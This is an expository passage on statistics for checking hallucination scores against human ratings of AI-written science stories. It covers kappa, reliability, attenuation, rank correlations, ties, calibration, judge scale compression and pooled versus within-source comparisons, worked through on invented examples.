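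The checkers also decided whether the narrator's viewpoint warranted each distortion. For example, a victim may leave out something they could not have known, but no narrator may leave out the person responsible for the harm. The checkers judged about a third of the distortions to be warranted. The resulting dataset, ReTold-2k, records each model's judgments separately and includes 911 on which the models disagreed.

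Three of the researchers independently relabelled 50 disputed cases as "warranted", "not warranted" or "no distortion". They measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of label pairs that agree, and Pₑ is the share that would agree if people assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions.

In 18 of the cases, the models had disagreed about whether a distortion was warranted. All three researchers gave the same label in two of these and three different labels in six. In the other ten, two agreed and one differed, so one pair in three matched. This gives

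Pₒ = (2 × 1 + 10 × ⅓ + 6 × 0) / 18 = 0.296.

Of the 54 labels, 22 were "warranted", 17 "not warranted" and 15 "no distortion", so

Pₑ = (22/54)² + (17/54)² + (15/54)² = 0.342.

Kappa is therefore (0.296 − 0.342) / (1 − 0.342), or −0.07. Kappa was 0.38 in the 32 cases where the models had disagreed about whether a distortion occurred.

A kappa of −0.07 from 18 cases is hard to distinguish from zero, so it doesn't show that the researchers disagreed more than chance would predict. But their labels show very different standards. One called 15 of the 18 distortions warranted and none unwarranted, while another called two warranted and 12 unwarranted.

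Park and colleagues seem to overstate their agreement when they say that they converged on whether a distortion had occurred and differed only on whether it was warranted. All three agreed in only 13 of the 32 cases about occurrence. Even in the 18 cases about warrant, one researcher saw no distortion in eight and another saw none in only three, so those two disagreed about whether a distortion had occurred in at least five cases.

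We also can't use these figures to estimate how often people would disagree about ordinary stories, because the models had already disagreed on all 50 cases. *LongNovel* (2026), a dataset of hallucinations in summaries of novels, reports agreement between 0.82 and 1.00, but its design filters out ambiguous cases. Agreement on a random sample of science stories would probably fall between these figures and *LongNovel*'s.

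Kappa also depends on how common each label is. In *SimInter* (2026), two annotators agreed on 93.3% of claims when the labels were reduced to supported and unsupported, yet kappa was only 0.20. They rarely called a claim unsupported, so chance would have produced agreement on about 92% of claims. For reasons like this, *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) advises against fixed descriptions such as "good" or "poor" agreement. Its main example is that strongly negative values may be impossible with more than two annotators. When three people answer yes or no, at least two must give the same answer.

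### Random noise and averaging

The basic form of kappa treats ratings of 1 and 2 as just as different as ratings of 1 and 5. For graded ratings, a more useful quantity is reliability, the share of the variation between stories that would recur if someone repeated the measurement. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, treat each measurement as a target value plus noise. If the target values have variance τ² and the noise has variance σ², the reliability of one measurement is

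ρ₁ = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Suppose a second rater scores the ten invented stories:

| Story | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rating | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Second rating | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The correlation between the two sets is 0.51, which is an estimate of the reliability of a single rating. Averaging several ratings cancels some of the noise. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of K ratings:

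ρ_K = Kρ₁ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ₁).

With ρ₁ = 0.51, the average of two ratings has a reliability of 0.68, and the average of four has a reliability of 0.81. But ten stories are far too few to estimate ρ₁ well. Its approximate 95% interval runs from −0.17 to 0.86.

Single ratings can be much noisier than this. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe streets looked in photographs, and a single rating had a reliability of 0.138. Averaging about seven ratings per image raised it to 0.525, and by the formula it would take about 25 ratings to reach 0.8.

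Averaging ratings cannot remove an error that the raters share, such as missing the murder in the Valentine's story. It can also hide real disagreement. If half the raters think the sunrise scene is fine and half think it is a serious fabrication, the average will be a middling rating that nobody gave. Park and colleagues left their labels unaggregated for this reason.

A strict rater has little effect on how the stories rank if everyone rates every story, because shifting all of one person's ratings by the same amount doesn't change the order of the averages. But if different people rate different stories, a story can look worse just because a strict rater rated it.

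Reliability also depends on which stories are in the test. If the noise has a variance of 0.5 and the stories' target values have a variance of 1.5, reliability is 0.75. If the same raters score more similar stories, whose target values have a variance of 0.5, reliability falls to 0.5. Reliability measured on a set with many bad stories may therefore be higher than it would be on a set in which nearly all the stories are good.

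### How noise shrinks a correlation

Noise makes the scores and the ratings more spread out without making them rise and fall together, so it pulls the correlation between them towards zero. The psychologist Charles Spearman published a formula for this effect, called attenuation, in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the ratings).

If the true correlation is 0.6, the score's reliability is 0.9 and the ratings' reliability is 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.6 × √(0.9 × 0.5), or 0.40. Averaging four such ratings per story would raise their reliability to 0.8 and the observed correlation to about 0.51. Noisy ratings may therefore partly explain a modest correlation.

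The score's reliability needs measuring too. A count of names gives the same result each time it is run on the same story, but a language-model judge may give a different answer on each run or with a slightly different prompt. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) estimated the reliability of its model's scores by comparing ten variants of the model, and included that estimate when calculating how closely the scores could match human ratings.

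Dividing the observed correlation by the square root in Spearman's formula gives an estimate of the true correlation. Li and Ni list three assumptions behind this correction:

- The noise averages to zero for every story.
- Errors in the score are independent of errors in the ratings.
- No rater or run of the scorer shifts all the stories at once.

Independence is the most doubtful of these assumptions for hallucinations. A language-model judge and a hurried reader might miss the same fluent but false sentence. Shared errors raise the observed correlation, and the correction then raises it further. In one of Li and Ni's simulations, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors added 0.15 to the estimate. Spearman's formula applies to Pearson correlations and is only approximate for ranks, especially when a 1-to-5 scale produces many ties.

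The corrected correlation is more uncertain than the observed one because the reliabilities are also estimates. Suppose the observed correlation is 0.40, the score's reliability is 0.9, and the ratings' reliability could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. The corrected correlation could then be anywhere from 0.77 down to 0.50, even before allowing for uncertainty in the 0.40. It therefore needs its own interval, which should account for uncertainty in the observed correlation and in both reliabilities.

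When reliability is low, the correction can fail. Li and Ni applied it to two measures of how hard images are for a model to learn, in 100 classes of about 500 images each. In 70 classes the result was above 1 or below −1, which is impossible for a true correlation. In simulations with reliabilities of 0.2, their intervals for the true correlation averaged about 1.9 wide, nearly the full range from −1 to 1.

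They recommend correcting only when both reliabilities are clearly above zero, and then dividing by cautious upper estimates of them. With 500 simulated items, this cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. With 50 items and reliabilities of 0.2, their procedure made no correction 87% of the time. Many tests on stories may be small enough to have the same problem.

An editor may also want to correct only for noise in the ratings, since noise in the score will still be there when the editor uses it. This correction gives 0.40 / √0.5, or about 0.57, which estimates how well the score as it stands would correlate with noise-free ratings.

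### Why a score can beat human agreement

A score can correlate more strongly with the average of several raters than two individual raters correlate with each other. Two single ratings both contain noise, while a perfect score contains none and the average contains less than a single rating does. Agreement between individual raters is therefore not the highest correlation a score could reach with an average, although researchers often treat it that way.

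When ratings are noisy, a perfect score's expected correlation with them is the square root of their reliability, often called the noise ceiling. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.5, two raters will correlate at about 0.5. A perfect score would correlate at 0.71 with one rater and at 0.89 with the average of four. A score that correlates at 0.6 with that average is above the 0.5 correlation between two raters but still far below the 0.89 ceiling.

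Ratings of English learners' speech show how large the difference can be. Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, used a set in which about 80 trained raters had judged each speech. For fluency, the correlations were:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One rater with another | 0.39 |
| One rater with the average | 0.62 |
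| Automatic score with the average | 0.82 |
| Perfect score with the average (theoretical) | 0.99 |

The automatic score matched the group's average rating better than 81% of the individual raters did. That makes it a good substitute for one rater, but the result doesn't show that the score judges fluency better than the group, since the group's average is the standard.

The noise ceiling is also an estimate, and a score can exceed it by luck in a small sample or because its errors match the raters'. The ceiling may also hide differences in how much raters disagree about each story. For example, they might all give a plain, accurate story a 1 but split widely over one full of metaphors. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) proposes a way to estimate the ceiling when the noise varies from item to item. The method needs more than one rating for at least some stories, because a single rating can't show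 how much people disagree.

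## Measuring whether two orderings match

There are several ways to measure how well the stories' scores match their ratings. On the ten invented stories, the results range from 0.58 to 0.84. The measures count different things and treat ties differently, so their values can't be compared directly.

### Correlating values and ranks

Pearson's r measures how close the stories lie to a straight line when their ratings are plotted against their scores. If story i has score xᵢ and rating yᵢ, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, then

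r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²].

A story raises r if its score and rating are both above average or both below, and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. The ten stories have an average score of 0.359 and an average rating of 2.6, which gives

r = 1.416 / √(0.2997 × 14.4) = 0.68.

Pearson's r treats the step from a rating of 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which raters may not intend. It also depends on the spacing of the scores, so squaring every score lowers r to 0.59 even though the stories stay in the same order. A single unusual story can also have a large effect. Without J, which has the highest score but a middling rating, r would be 0.83.

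Spearman's rho depends much less on spacing because it replaces the scores and ratings with ranks. Stories with the same rating each get the average of the ranks they occupy. A and C occupy ranks 1 and 2, the two lowest, so each gets 1.5.

| Story | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Rating rank | 1.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 7 | 10 | 7 |

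Rho is Pearson's r calculated on these ranks, and here it is 0.78. Textbooks often give a shortcut,

rho = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where d is the difference between a story's two ranks and n is the number of stories. The shortcut is exact only without ties. The squared differences here add up to 35.5, so it gives 0.785 instead of the correct 0.779. With many ties the error can be much larger.

Squaring the scores doesn't change rho, and removing J raises it only to 0.82. Rho measures monotonic association, so it can miss a strong relationship that changes direction. If the best and worst stories both got high scores and the middling ones got low scores, rho could be close to zero.

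An early test of this kind on whole passages evaluated SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method that checks whether a model's repeated answers contradict each other. Its developers had GPT-3 write passages about people, labelled the facts by hand, and correlated the method's passage scores with the labels. SelfCheckGPT's scores correlated more strongly with the labels than scores based on the model's word probabilities did. The result is now mainly of historical interest because GPT-3 is out of date, although *SpanUQ* (2026) still uses SelfCheckGPT as a baseline.

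Any correlation also depends on which way the score runs. If a high score means a faithful story, an accurate score will correlate negatively with severity ratings. Reversing the whole score changes only the sign of the correlation, but reversing some parts of a composite score can also change how it orders the stories. Cherif expected a positive correlation between a composite hallucination score and an automatic measure of answer quality, but found −0.208. Reversing two components that ran the wrong way changed the correlation to 0.103.

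### Counting pairs

The other measures compare stories two at a time. Ten stories form 45 pairs. People gave both stories the same rating in 7 of these pairs, which leaves 38 that the ratings put in order. The score puts 32 of them in the same order and 6 in the opposite order: B and C, D and E, D and F, G and H, G and J, and I and J.

Let C be the number of pairs in the same order, D the number in the opposite order, and N the number of all pairs. Nᵣ is the number of pairs with different ratings, and Nₛ the number with different scores. No two of the ten stories have the same score, so Nₛ is 45. The four measures are:

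- Kendall's tau-a = (C − D) / N = 26/45 = 0.58
- Kendall's tau-b = (C − D) / √(Nᵣ × Nₛ) = 26/√(38 × 45) = 0.63
- Goodman and Kruskal's gamma = (C − D) / (C + D) = 26/38 = 0.68
- Pairwise accuracy = C / Nᵣ = 32/38 = 0.84

Pairwise accuracy is the easiest measure to explain. If people rate two of these stories differently, there is an 84% chance that the score puts them in the right order. Guessing would get 50%. When no scores are tied, pairwise accuracy is (gamma + 1)/2, so the gamma of 0.68 and the accuracy of 0.84 contain the same information.

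Some of the measures can't reach 1 on these stories because people rated some stories the same, and even a score that never put a better story above a worse one would have to separate them. The last column below shows the best possible result, with the same ten scores reassigned to the stories in the ideal order.

| Measure | Ten stories | Best possible |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 0.68 | 0.98 |
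| Spearman's rho | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Tau-a | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Tau-b | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Gamma | 0.68 | 1 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.84 | 1 |

Ties keep tau-a from reaching 1, so a tau-a of 0.58 indicates closer agreement than it appears to. Tau-b partly corrects for ties, but it can reach 1 only if the score and the ratings tie exactly the same pairs, which rarely happens when a continuous score is compared with a five-point scale.

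All the pair-based measures count a small mistake as much as a large one. Putting H (rated 3) above G (rated 4) counts the same as putting a story rated 1 above a story rated 5. Five of the score's six mistakes are on pairs rated one point apart. It orders 14 of those 19 pairs correctly (74%), compared with 18 of the 19 pairs rated at least two points apart (95%). If a one-point difference could easily be noise in the ratings, the 95% figure is the fairer test. Both figures are worth reporting, because leaving out close pairs nearly always makes a score look better.

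### The area under the ROC curve

Earlier sections used the AUROC to evaluate detectors. It is pairwise accuracy, with half credit for equal scores, for ratings that have only two values, such as "hallucinated" and "acceptable".

The name comes from a graph, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It shows the share of hallucinated stories a cut-off catches against the share of acceptable stories it wrongly flags, for every possible cut-off. Suppose a rating of 3 or more counts as hallucinated, so there are five stories in each class. Lowering the cut-off from the top flags J, I, H and G before any acceptable story, so the curve rises straight to 0.8. The next two stories, F and E, are acceptable, so the curve runs across to 0.4 at a height of 0.8. Then D takes it up to 1, and the remaining acceptable stories, C, B and A, take it across to the right-hand edge. The area underneath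 is

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.92.

This matches the earlier count of 23 pairs out of 25. Each pair of one hallucinated and one acceptable story corresponds to a 0.2 by 0.2 square in the graph, which lies below the curve if the pair is in the right order.

No threshold on the score is needed, because the curve covers all of them. But the ratings do need a threshold, and moving it changes the result:

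| Rating that counts as hallucinated | Pairs in the right order | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 15 of 16 | 0.94 |
| 3 or more | 23 of 25 | 0.92 |
| 4 or more | 13 of 16 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 8 of 9 | 0.89 |

The AUROC of 0.92 is higher than the overall pairwise accuracy of 0.84 because it excludes 13 pairs of stories within the same class, and the score orders only nine of those correctly. Those pairs don't matter if an editor only wants to separate acceptable stories from bad ones, but if the editor also wants to know which of two bad stories is worse, the AUROC leaves out many of the score's mistakes.

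### Why ties matter

Ties become more common as texts improve, because more texts get the best rating. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) studied ties in machine translation, where researchers compare automatic quality metrics with expert ratings. When experts rated different English-to-German translations of the same sentence, they gave both translations the same rating in 53% of pairs. In most of those ties, both translations were free of errors.

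In one example, people give six texts error scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so its only mistake is swapping the two worst texts. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. It never gives a worse text a lower error score than a better one, but it gives different scores to the four texts that people rated equally good.

| Measure | Metric that swaps two texts | Metric that never gives ties |
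|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Tau-b | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Gamma | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Share of all pairs right, including ties | 0.93 | 0.60 |

Deutsch and colleagues prefer the measure in the last row. They also call it pairwise accuracy, but it counts a pair with tied ratings as correct only if the metric ties that pair too. On the ten invented stories it would be 32/45, or 0.71, because the score misses all seven ties.

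Continuous scores are almost never exactly tied, so this measure would put them at a disadvantage. To correct this, Deutsch and colleagues treat two scores as tied if they differ by less than some margin, and choose the margin that gives the best accuracy. For the ten stories, the best margin is zero. E and F have the same rating, and their scores differ by 0.05. But the scores of F and G also differ by 0.05, and people rated those stories 2 and 4. A margin wide enough to tie E and F would also tie F and G.

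The choice of measure can change which metric looks best. GEMBA-GPT-4, which prompts GPT-4 to rate a translation, gave many tied scores. Among 18 metrics, it ranked first by tau-b, sixth by accuracy with the chosen margin, and fifteenth by a variant of tau that counts every tie in the metric's scores as a mistake.

Breaking ties at random can raise a metric's score on that variant. MaTESe, another metric with many ties, scored −0.459, but random tie-breaking would have raised this to about 0.15. Pairwise accuracy, as defined for the ten stories, has the same weakness because it gives no credit when two scores are equal. A count of unsupported names often gives several stories a score of 0, and adding a tiny random number to each score would raise the count's accuracy on average. Giving half credit for tied scores, as the AUROC does, removes the advantage of breaking ties at random.

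Rewarding ties also lets a metric score fairly well without distinguishing between translations. In the English-to-German test, a metric that gave every translation the same score would have got 53.4% of pairs right, and the best real metric got only 60.5%. The chosen margin may also fail on new data. For Chinese-to-English translation, the margin that worked best on one year's test did not carry over to the next year's, probably because the share of tied ratings had risen from 23% to 41%.

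Whether a score should reproduce ties in the ratings depends on what those ties mean. Deutsch and colleagues had detailed error counts from expert translators, so two translations with no errors probably were equally good. A 2 from a single rater on a five-point scale is much coarser, and E and F could differ in ways the scale can't record. For scores like the one in the example, it seems better to leave out pairs with tied ratings, give half credit for tied scores, and report how many pairs were left out.

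Ties can also result from applying a score at the wrong level. Some methods score a whole response and assign that score to every phrase in it. *SpanUQ* points out that even a perfect response score then can't separate the correct phrases from the incorrect ones. A risk score for a whole story has the same limit, so it should be tested on whole stories.

### When every rating is the same

Suppose all ten stories were flawless and everyone rated them 1. Pearson's r, rho and tau-b would be undefined because they would require dividing by zero, and gamma and pairwise accuracy would have no usable pairs. Tau-a would be 0, which looks like a failure even though there was no order to find. If the ratings varied but every score were the same, r, rho and tau-b would again be undefined.

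Correlations are often undefined for some groups when researchers calculate them within many small groups and average the results. Software usually drops the undefined groups, which can distort a comparison. In the English-to-German test, MaTESe had an average tau-b of 0.281, and Metric-X had 0.270. But MaTESe's average covered only 773 groups, while Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773 groups, Metric-X did better than MaTESe, with 0.296. Deutsch and colleagues also found that rounding Metric-X's scores into a few broad categories raised its average a great deal, partly because more groups then dropped out.

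SHROOM-Visions 2026 is a competition for systems that detect hallucinations in answers about images. Each system gives every character in an answer a probability of being part of a hallucination. The organisers calculate rho between those probabilities and the share of annotators who marked each character, then average over the answers. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a rule for answers where rho is undefined because the annotators or the system marked nothing. The system scores 1 if neither marked anything and 0 if only one did.

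The rule keeps every answer in the average, but it also gives points to a system that never marks a hallucination. The competition's simplest baseline was such a system, and it scored 0.155 in English and 0.255 in Chinese, the shares of answers in which annotators found no hallucination. The best English system scored 0.554. Its average on answers with hallucinations could be about 0.47 if it handled all the answers without hallucinations correctly, or about 0.66 if it got them all wrong. The overall score can't distinguish these cases, and Vázquez and colleagues suggest adding a separate measure for answers without hallucinations.

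The same exact-match rule would work badly for continuous story scores. A score might give ten flawless stories values between 0.01 and 0.02, and the rule would count this as a failure because the values are not identical. It would be better to call the correlation undefined, report how many groups this affects, and compare different scores only on groups where every score has a defined correlation. A ranking can't show whether the scores for flawless stories are suitably low, so that has to be checked separately.

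### Agreement in value

Two sets of numbers can rise and fall together while one is always much lower. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (Pinto, Labaki and Miani, 2026), 50 technology and security professionals and five language models rated the same 18 descriptions of a company's security practices from 0 (low risk) to 10 (high risk). The models' average ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.81 with the people's, but they were lower for all 18 descriptions, with an overall average of 1.94 compared with 3.60.

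Pearson's r is unaffected by this gap because it measures each rating relative to its own group's average. The concordance correlation coefficient, which the statistician Lawrence Lin proposed in 1989, also takes the gap into account:

concordance = 2sₓᵧ / [sₓ² + sᵧ² + (x̄ − ȳ)²].

Here sₓ² and sᵧ² are the variances of the two sets of ratings, and sₓᵧ is their covariance, a measure of how much they vary together. The coefficient is 1 only if the two ratings in every pair are identical. For the averages Pinto and colleagues report, it is about 0.22. Adding 1.66 points to every model rating would raise it to 0.76 and leave Pearson's r at 0.81.

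Even r = 0.81 overstates how well the models ranked the risks. Much of the correlation comes from one description, of a company that had listed only 85% of its software, which both people and models rated the riskiest. Without it, r falls to 0.66. Spearman's rho for all 18 descriptions is about 0.67. People and models clearly disagreed about one company that had listed about 98% of its hardware. The models rated its risk second-lowest, while people rated it slightly above average.

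ChatGPT's results show how association and agreement can point in opposite directions:

| Group of people | Pearson correlation with ChatGPT | People's average | ChatGPT's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 senior staff and specialists | 0.85 | 3.87 | 2.92 |
| 18 others | 0.52 | 3.12 | 2.92 |

ChatGPT's ratings correlated more strongly with the senior group's but were closer to the less senior group's average. Pinto and colleagues say all the models differed significantly from the less senior group, but their table lists a p-value of 0.319 for ChatGPT, which is not significant. The lower correlation with the less senior group may partly reflect noise, since an average of 18 people's ratings is less reliable than an average of 32.

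The models gave lower risk ratings than people did. Pinto and colleagues conclude that models underestimate risk, but nobody knew the true risks, so the people's ratings may instead have been too high. Most of the descriptions were reassuring, and the people disagreed widely among themselves.

Agreement in value doesn't apply to the ten invented stories, because a risk score of 0.36 and a human rating of 2 are on different scales. It matters if a language-model judge uses the same 1-to-5 scale as the human raters. An editor used to rejecting stories that people rate 4 or more could then let bad ones through if the judge consistently gives lower ratings than people do.

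### Judges that squeeze the scale

A judge can also use too little of the scale. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, tested three models as judges on 5,717 answers about images that people had rated from 1 to 5, where 5 is best. The averages below follow from the biases they report.

| Human rating | LLaVA-Critic | Phi-4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
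| 1 | 2.73 | 2.98 | 1.89 |
| 2 | 3.21 | 3.13 | 2.43 |
| 3 | 3.79 | 3.34 | 3.23 |
| 4 | 4.10 | 3.65 | 3.85 |
| 5 | 4.26 | 3.96 | 4.13 |

Every judge's average score rises with the human rating, so the order is right on average. But Phi-4's averages cover less than one point of a four-point range. Its overall bias is only +0.08 because its errors nearly cancel out, so that figure greatly understates its errors on very good and very bad answers.

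Part of this squeezing would occur even with a good judge, because each answer had only one human rating. Some answers got a 1 because the rater was too harsh, and another person would probably rate them higher. The same pattern appears in the ten invented stories, which two people rated. The second rater gave an average of 1.5 to the stories that the original rater gave a 1, and an average of only 3 to the two that the original rater gave a 4 or 5. The table therefore can't show how much of the squeezing the judges cause.

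Kumar and colleagues also measured how precisely a judge's output predicts the human rating. They used half the answers to learn how the two were related, and then gave each remaining answer a range designed to contain its human rating 90% of the time. They define the "ranking-scoring gap" as

gap = |r| − (1 − w/4),

where r is the Pearson correlation and w is the average width of the range, which can be at most 4. A large gap means a relatively high correlation with imprecise predictions.

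For LLaVA-Critic, chart questions had the highest correlation of the 14 task types, 0.507, but their ranges were 3.08 points wide. Their gap was 0.507 − 0.23 = 0.28. A set of questions based on Wikipedia images had a correlation of only 0.164 but narrower ranges, 2.38 points wide, and a gap of −0.24.

Kumar and colleagues take the chart result as a sign that a judge can order answers correctly without giving reliable scores. But a correlation of 0.507 is not very good for ordering either. If the scores and ratings followed bell curves, the judge would order about two-thirds of pairs correctly. The correlation is also too weak for precise predictions. If we use a straight line to predict ratings from scores, the typical error is √(1 − r²) times the spread of the ratings, or 86% of the spread when r = 0.507. Knowing the judge's score therefore reduces the typical error by only 14%.

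The ranges for the Wikipedia images are probably narrower because people's ratings of them varied less, which made the ratings easier to predict even with a poor judge. The difference between the two tasks may be due as much to the ratings as to the judge. On a separate set of image captions, with ratings averaged over several people, LLaVA-Critic did well at both ranking and scoring, with a correlation of 0.906 and ranges only 0.68 points wide.

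The comparison of judges gives clearer evidence that ranking and scoring differ. Gemini's scores correlated better with the human ratings than Phi-4's did (0.459 against 0.303), but Phi-4's were closer to them, with an average error of 1.01 points against 1.12. An editor choosing between two drafts would probably do better with Gemini, while one who needs the rating itself might prefer Phi-4.

### Calibration

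Calibration, which requires about 30% of stories scored 0.3 to be hallucinated, is different from both association and agreement.

A score can rank well without being calibrated. The ten invented scores average 0.359, so if they were probabilities, we would expect about 3.6 hallucinated stories. Five stories count as hallucinated if the cutoff is a rating of 3 or more, so the scores are too low on average. Only two count if the cutoff is 4, which makes the same scores too high. A score can also be calibrated without being able to rank. Giving every story a score of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated under the first cutoff, since half the stories are hallucinated, but its AUROC would be 0.5, no better than guessing.

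Researchers sometimes use the word "calibration" for what is really a rank correlation. *Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), by one of the teams in the competition, describes the correlation between predicted and annotated probabilities as a measure of "confidence calibration". The team's system raised this correlation from the baseline's 0.185 to 0.467, averaged over four languages. The competition uses Spearman's rho, which would stay the same if the system divided all its probabilities by ten. The improvement shows the system is better at picking out which characters are likely to be hallucinated, but its probabilities could still be far too high or too low.

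Of the three judges that Kumar and colleagues tested, Gemini had the highest correlation with human ratings. It gave its chosen rating a probability above 99% for 83% of the answers, but matched the human rating only 32% of the time.

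## Comparing like with like: sources, audiences and systems

The calculations so far have treated the ten invented stories as one list. But an editor often has to choose between several drafts about one paper, or between two systems that could write next month's stories, and rarely needs to know whether a story about batteries is more hallucinated than one about medical scans. A score can be good for one of these comparisons and bad for another.

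### Three comparisons

| Question | What to compare | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Does the score order all stories? | Every story with every other | Deciding which stories in a mixed pile to check first |
| Does it order stories from the same source? | Only stories about the same paper | Choosing the best of several drafts |
| Does it order systems? | Systems' average scores with their average ratings | Choosing a system |

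These comparisons are usually called pooled, within-source and system-level. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a fourth, which correlates scores with ratings among each system's own outputs, then averages the correlations across systems. It suits a team that has already chosen a system and wants to find its worst stories.

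Suppose the ten invented stories are about three papers. Leaving out pairs with the same rating, as before, gives these results:

| Paper | Stories | Pairs in the right order | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries | A, D, E, H | 4 of 5 | 0.63 |
| Medical scans | B, F, I | 2 of 2 | 0.87 |
| Film recommendations | C, G, J | 2 of 3 | 0.50 |

The average within-source rho is 0.67, compared with 0.78 for all ten stories together. The score orders 8 of the 10 same-paper pairs (80%) correctly, compared with 84% of all pairs.

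Averaging rho gives every paper the same weight, while counting pairs gives more weight to papers with more stories. A paper with ten stories has 45 pairs, the same total as 15 papers with three stories each. If a few papers have far more stories than the rest, calculating the accuracy for each paper and then averaging is better.

Pairs are easier to interpret than rho when groups are small. With two stories, rho can only be 1 or −1, and with three untied stories, only −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1. Groups this small are likely in practice. The dataset Argese and colleagues built for *SciTeller* has 190 human-written stories about 62 papers, about three per paper.

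### How pooling can mislead

Stories about the same paper may still be for different audiences. Here are eight more invented stories:

| Audience | Risk scores | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| General public | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

The score ranks the stories perfectly within each audience, so rho is 1, but rho is only 0.11 across all eight stories. The score counts metaphors as unsupported content, which raises it for every story in the public group, but the raters ignore metaphors because the task asked for them. The score orders all 12 same-audience pairs correctly, but only 3 of the 13 mixed-audience pairs with different ratings.

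The average scores even rank the two groups in the opposite order to the average ratings. The public stories have an average score of 0.65 and an average rating of 2.5, while the expert stories have a lower average score, 0.25, but a worse average rating, 3.5. If a different system had written each group, the score would favour the system with the worse rating.

For Pearson's r, a formula shows how the two effects combine:

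pooled r = r(between) × √(bₓbᵧ) + r(within) × √[(1 − bₓ)(1 − bᵧ)].

Here bₓ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the groups' averages, and bᵧ is the same share for ratings. The between-group correlation compares the groups' averages, and the within-group correlation compares the stories after subtracting their own group's average. In this example, bₓ is 0.76, bᵧ is 0.17, the between-group correlation is −1, and the within-group correlation is 1. The pooled r is therefore −0.36 + 0.45 = 0.09.

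An editor could rely on this score completely when choosing between drafts for one audience, but not when ranking drafts for different audiences together, where the pooled r is the relevant figure. Subtracting each audience's average score from the scores of its stories would raise the pooled r to 0.91. But this correction assumes that stories for the two audiences contain the same amount of hallucination on average. If writing for the public led to more fabrication, the correction would hide that difference.

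Pooling can also make a bad score look good. Suppose two stories about one paper have scores of 0.1 and 0.2 and ratings of 2 and 1, while two about another paper have scores of 0.8 and 0.9 and ratings of 5 and 4. The score ranks both same-paper pairs in the wrong order, yet the pooled rho is 0.6 because the score is higher for the paper with the worse stories.

Something similar may happen with real metrics. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) compares automatic metrics with human ratings of English-to-German translations. For each of 12 leading metrics, the pooled correlation is higher than the average within-source correlation, by between 0.03 and 0.12. One version of MetricX ranks first within sources, at 0.468, but fifth when pooled, at 0.501. Another version ranks first when pooled, at 0.575, but third within sources, at 0.460. The within-source gap between the two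 versions is only 0.008 and could be chance. The lower within-source correlations also may not indicate a flaw in the metrics, because translations of the same sentence probably differ less in quality, which makes them harder to rank.

A useful check is to measure how well a metric can do without using the output. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) uses "sentinel" metrics from a 2024 translation competition. One of them uses only the source text, so it gives every translation of a sentence the same score and can't help anyone choose between them. A version for science stories would predict a story's rating from the paper alone. If its pooled correlation with human ratings were 0.4, a risk score with a pooled correlation of 0.45 would be much less impressive.

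Researchers still disagree about which comparison to use. According to Deutsch and colleagues, the main annual competition for translation metrics used within-source correlations for years, switched to pooling in 2021, and used both in 2022. Gao and colleagues give the best evidence for pooling. They tested 32 metrics on six datasets, two of which contained generated stories, and found that the choice of grouping affected the metrics' ranking more than the choice of correlation coefficient did. Pooled Pearson correlations were best at telling metrics apart and gave the most consistent rankings across random halves of the inputs.

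Consistency is valuable, but a metric that mainly detects difficult sources could do well on both halves. I would use the within-source result when choosing between drafts, even if it is noisier.

### Why system averages look better

A score can be good for comparing systems even when it is poor for judging single stories. For *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (2024), Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel had language models rate 1,056 short fictional stories on six qualities, such as coherence and surprise. Hallucination was not one of the six, and the models are now old. Ratings from the best model, Beluga-13B, had an average Kendall correlation of 0.25 with human ratings of single stories. For systems' average ratings, the correlation was 0.70, close to the 0.73 for individual human raters.

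Without ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.25 means that about 62% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.70 means 85%. Chhun and colleagues concluded that language models could not be relied on to evaluate a single story but were more useful for choosing between systems. Even that use was uncertain, because the best older metric reached 0.57 at system level and the tests found only weak evidence that Beluga-13B was better.

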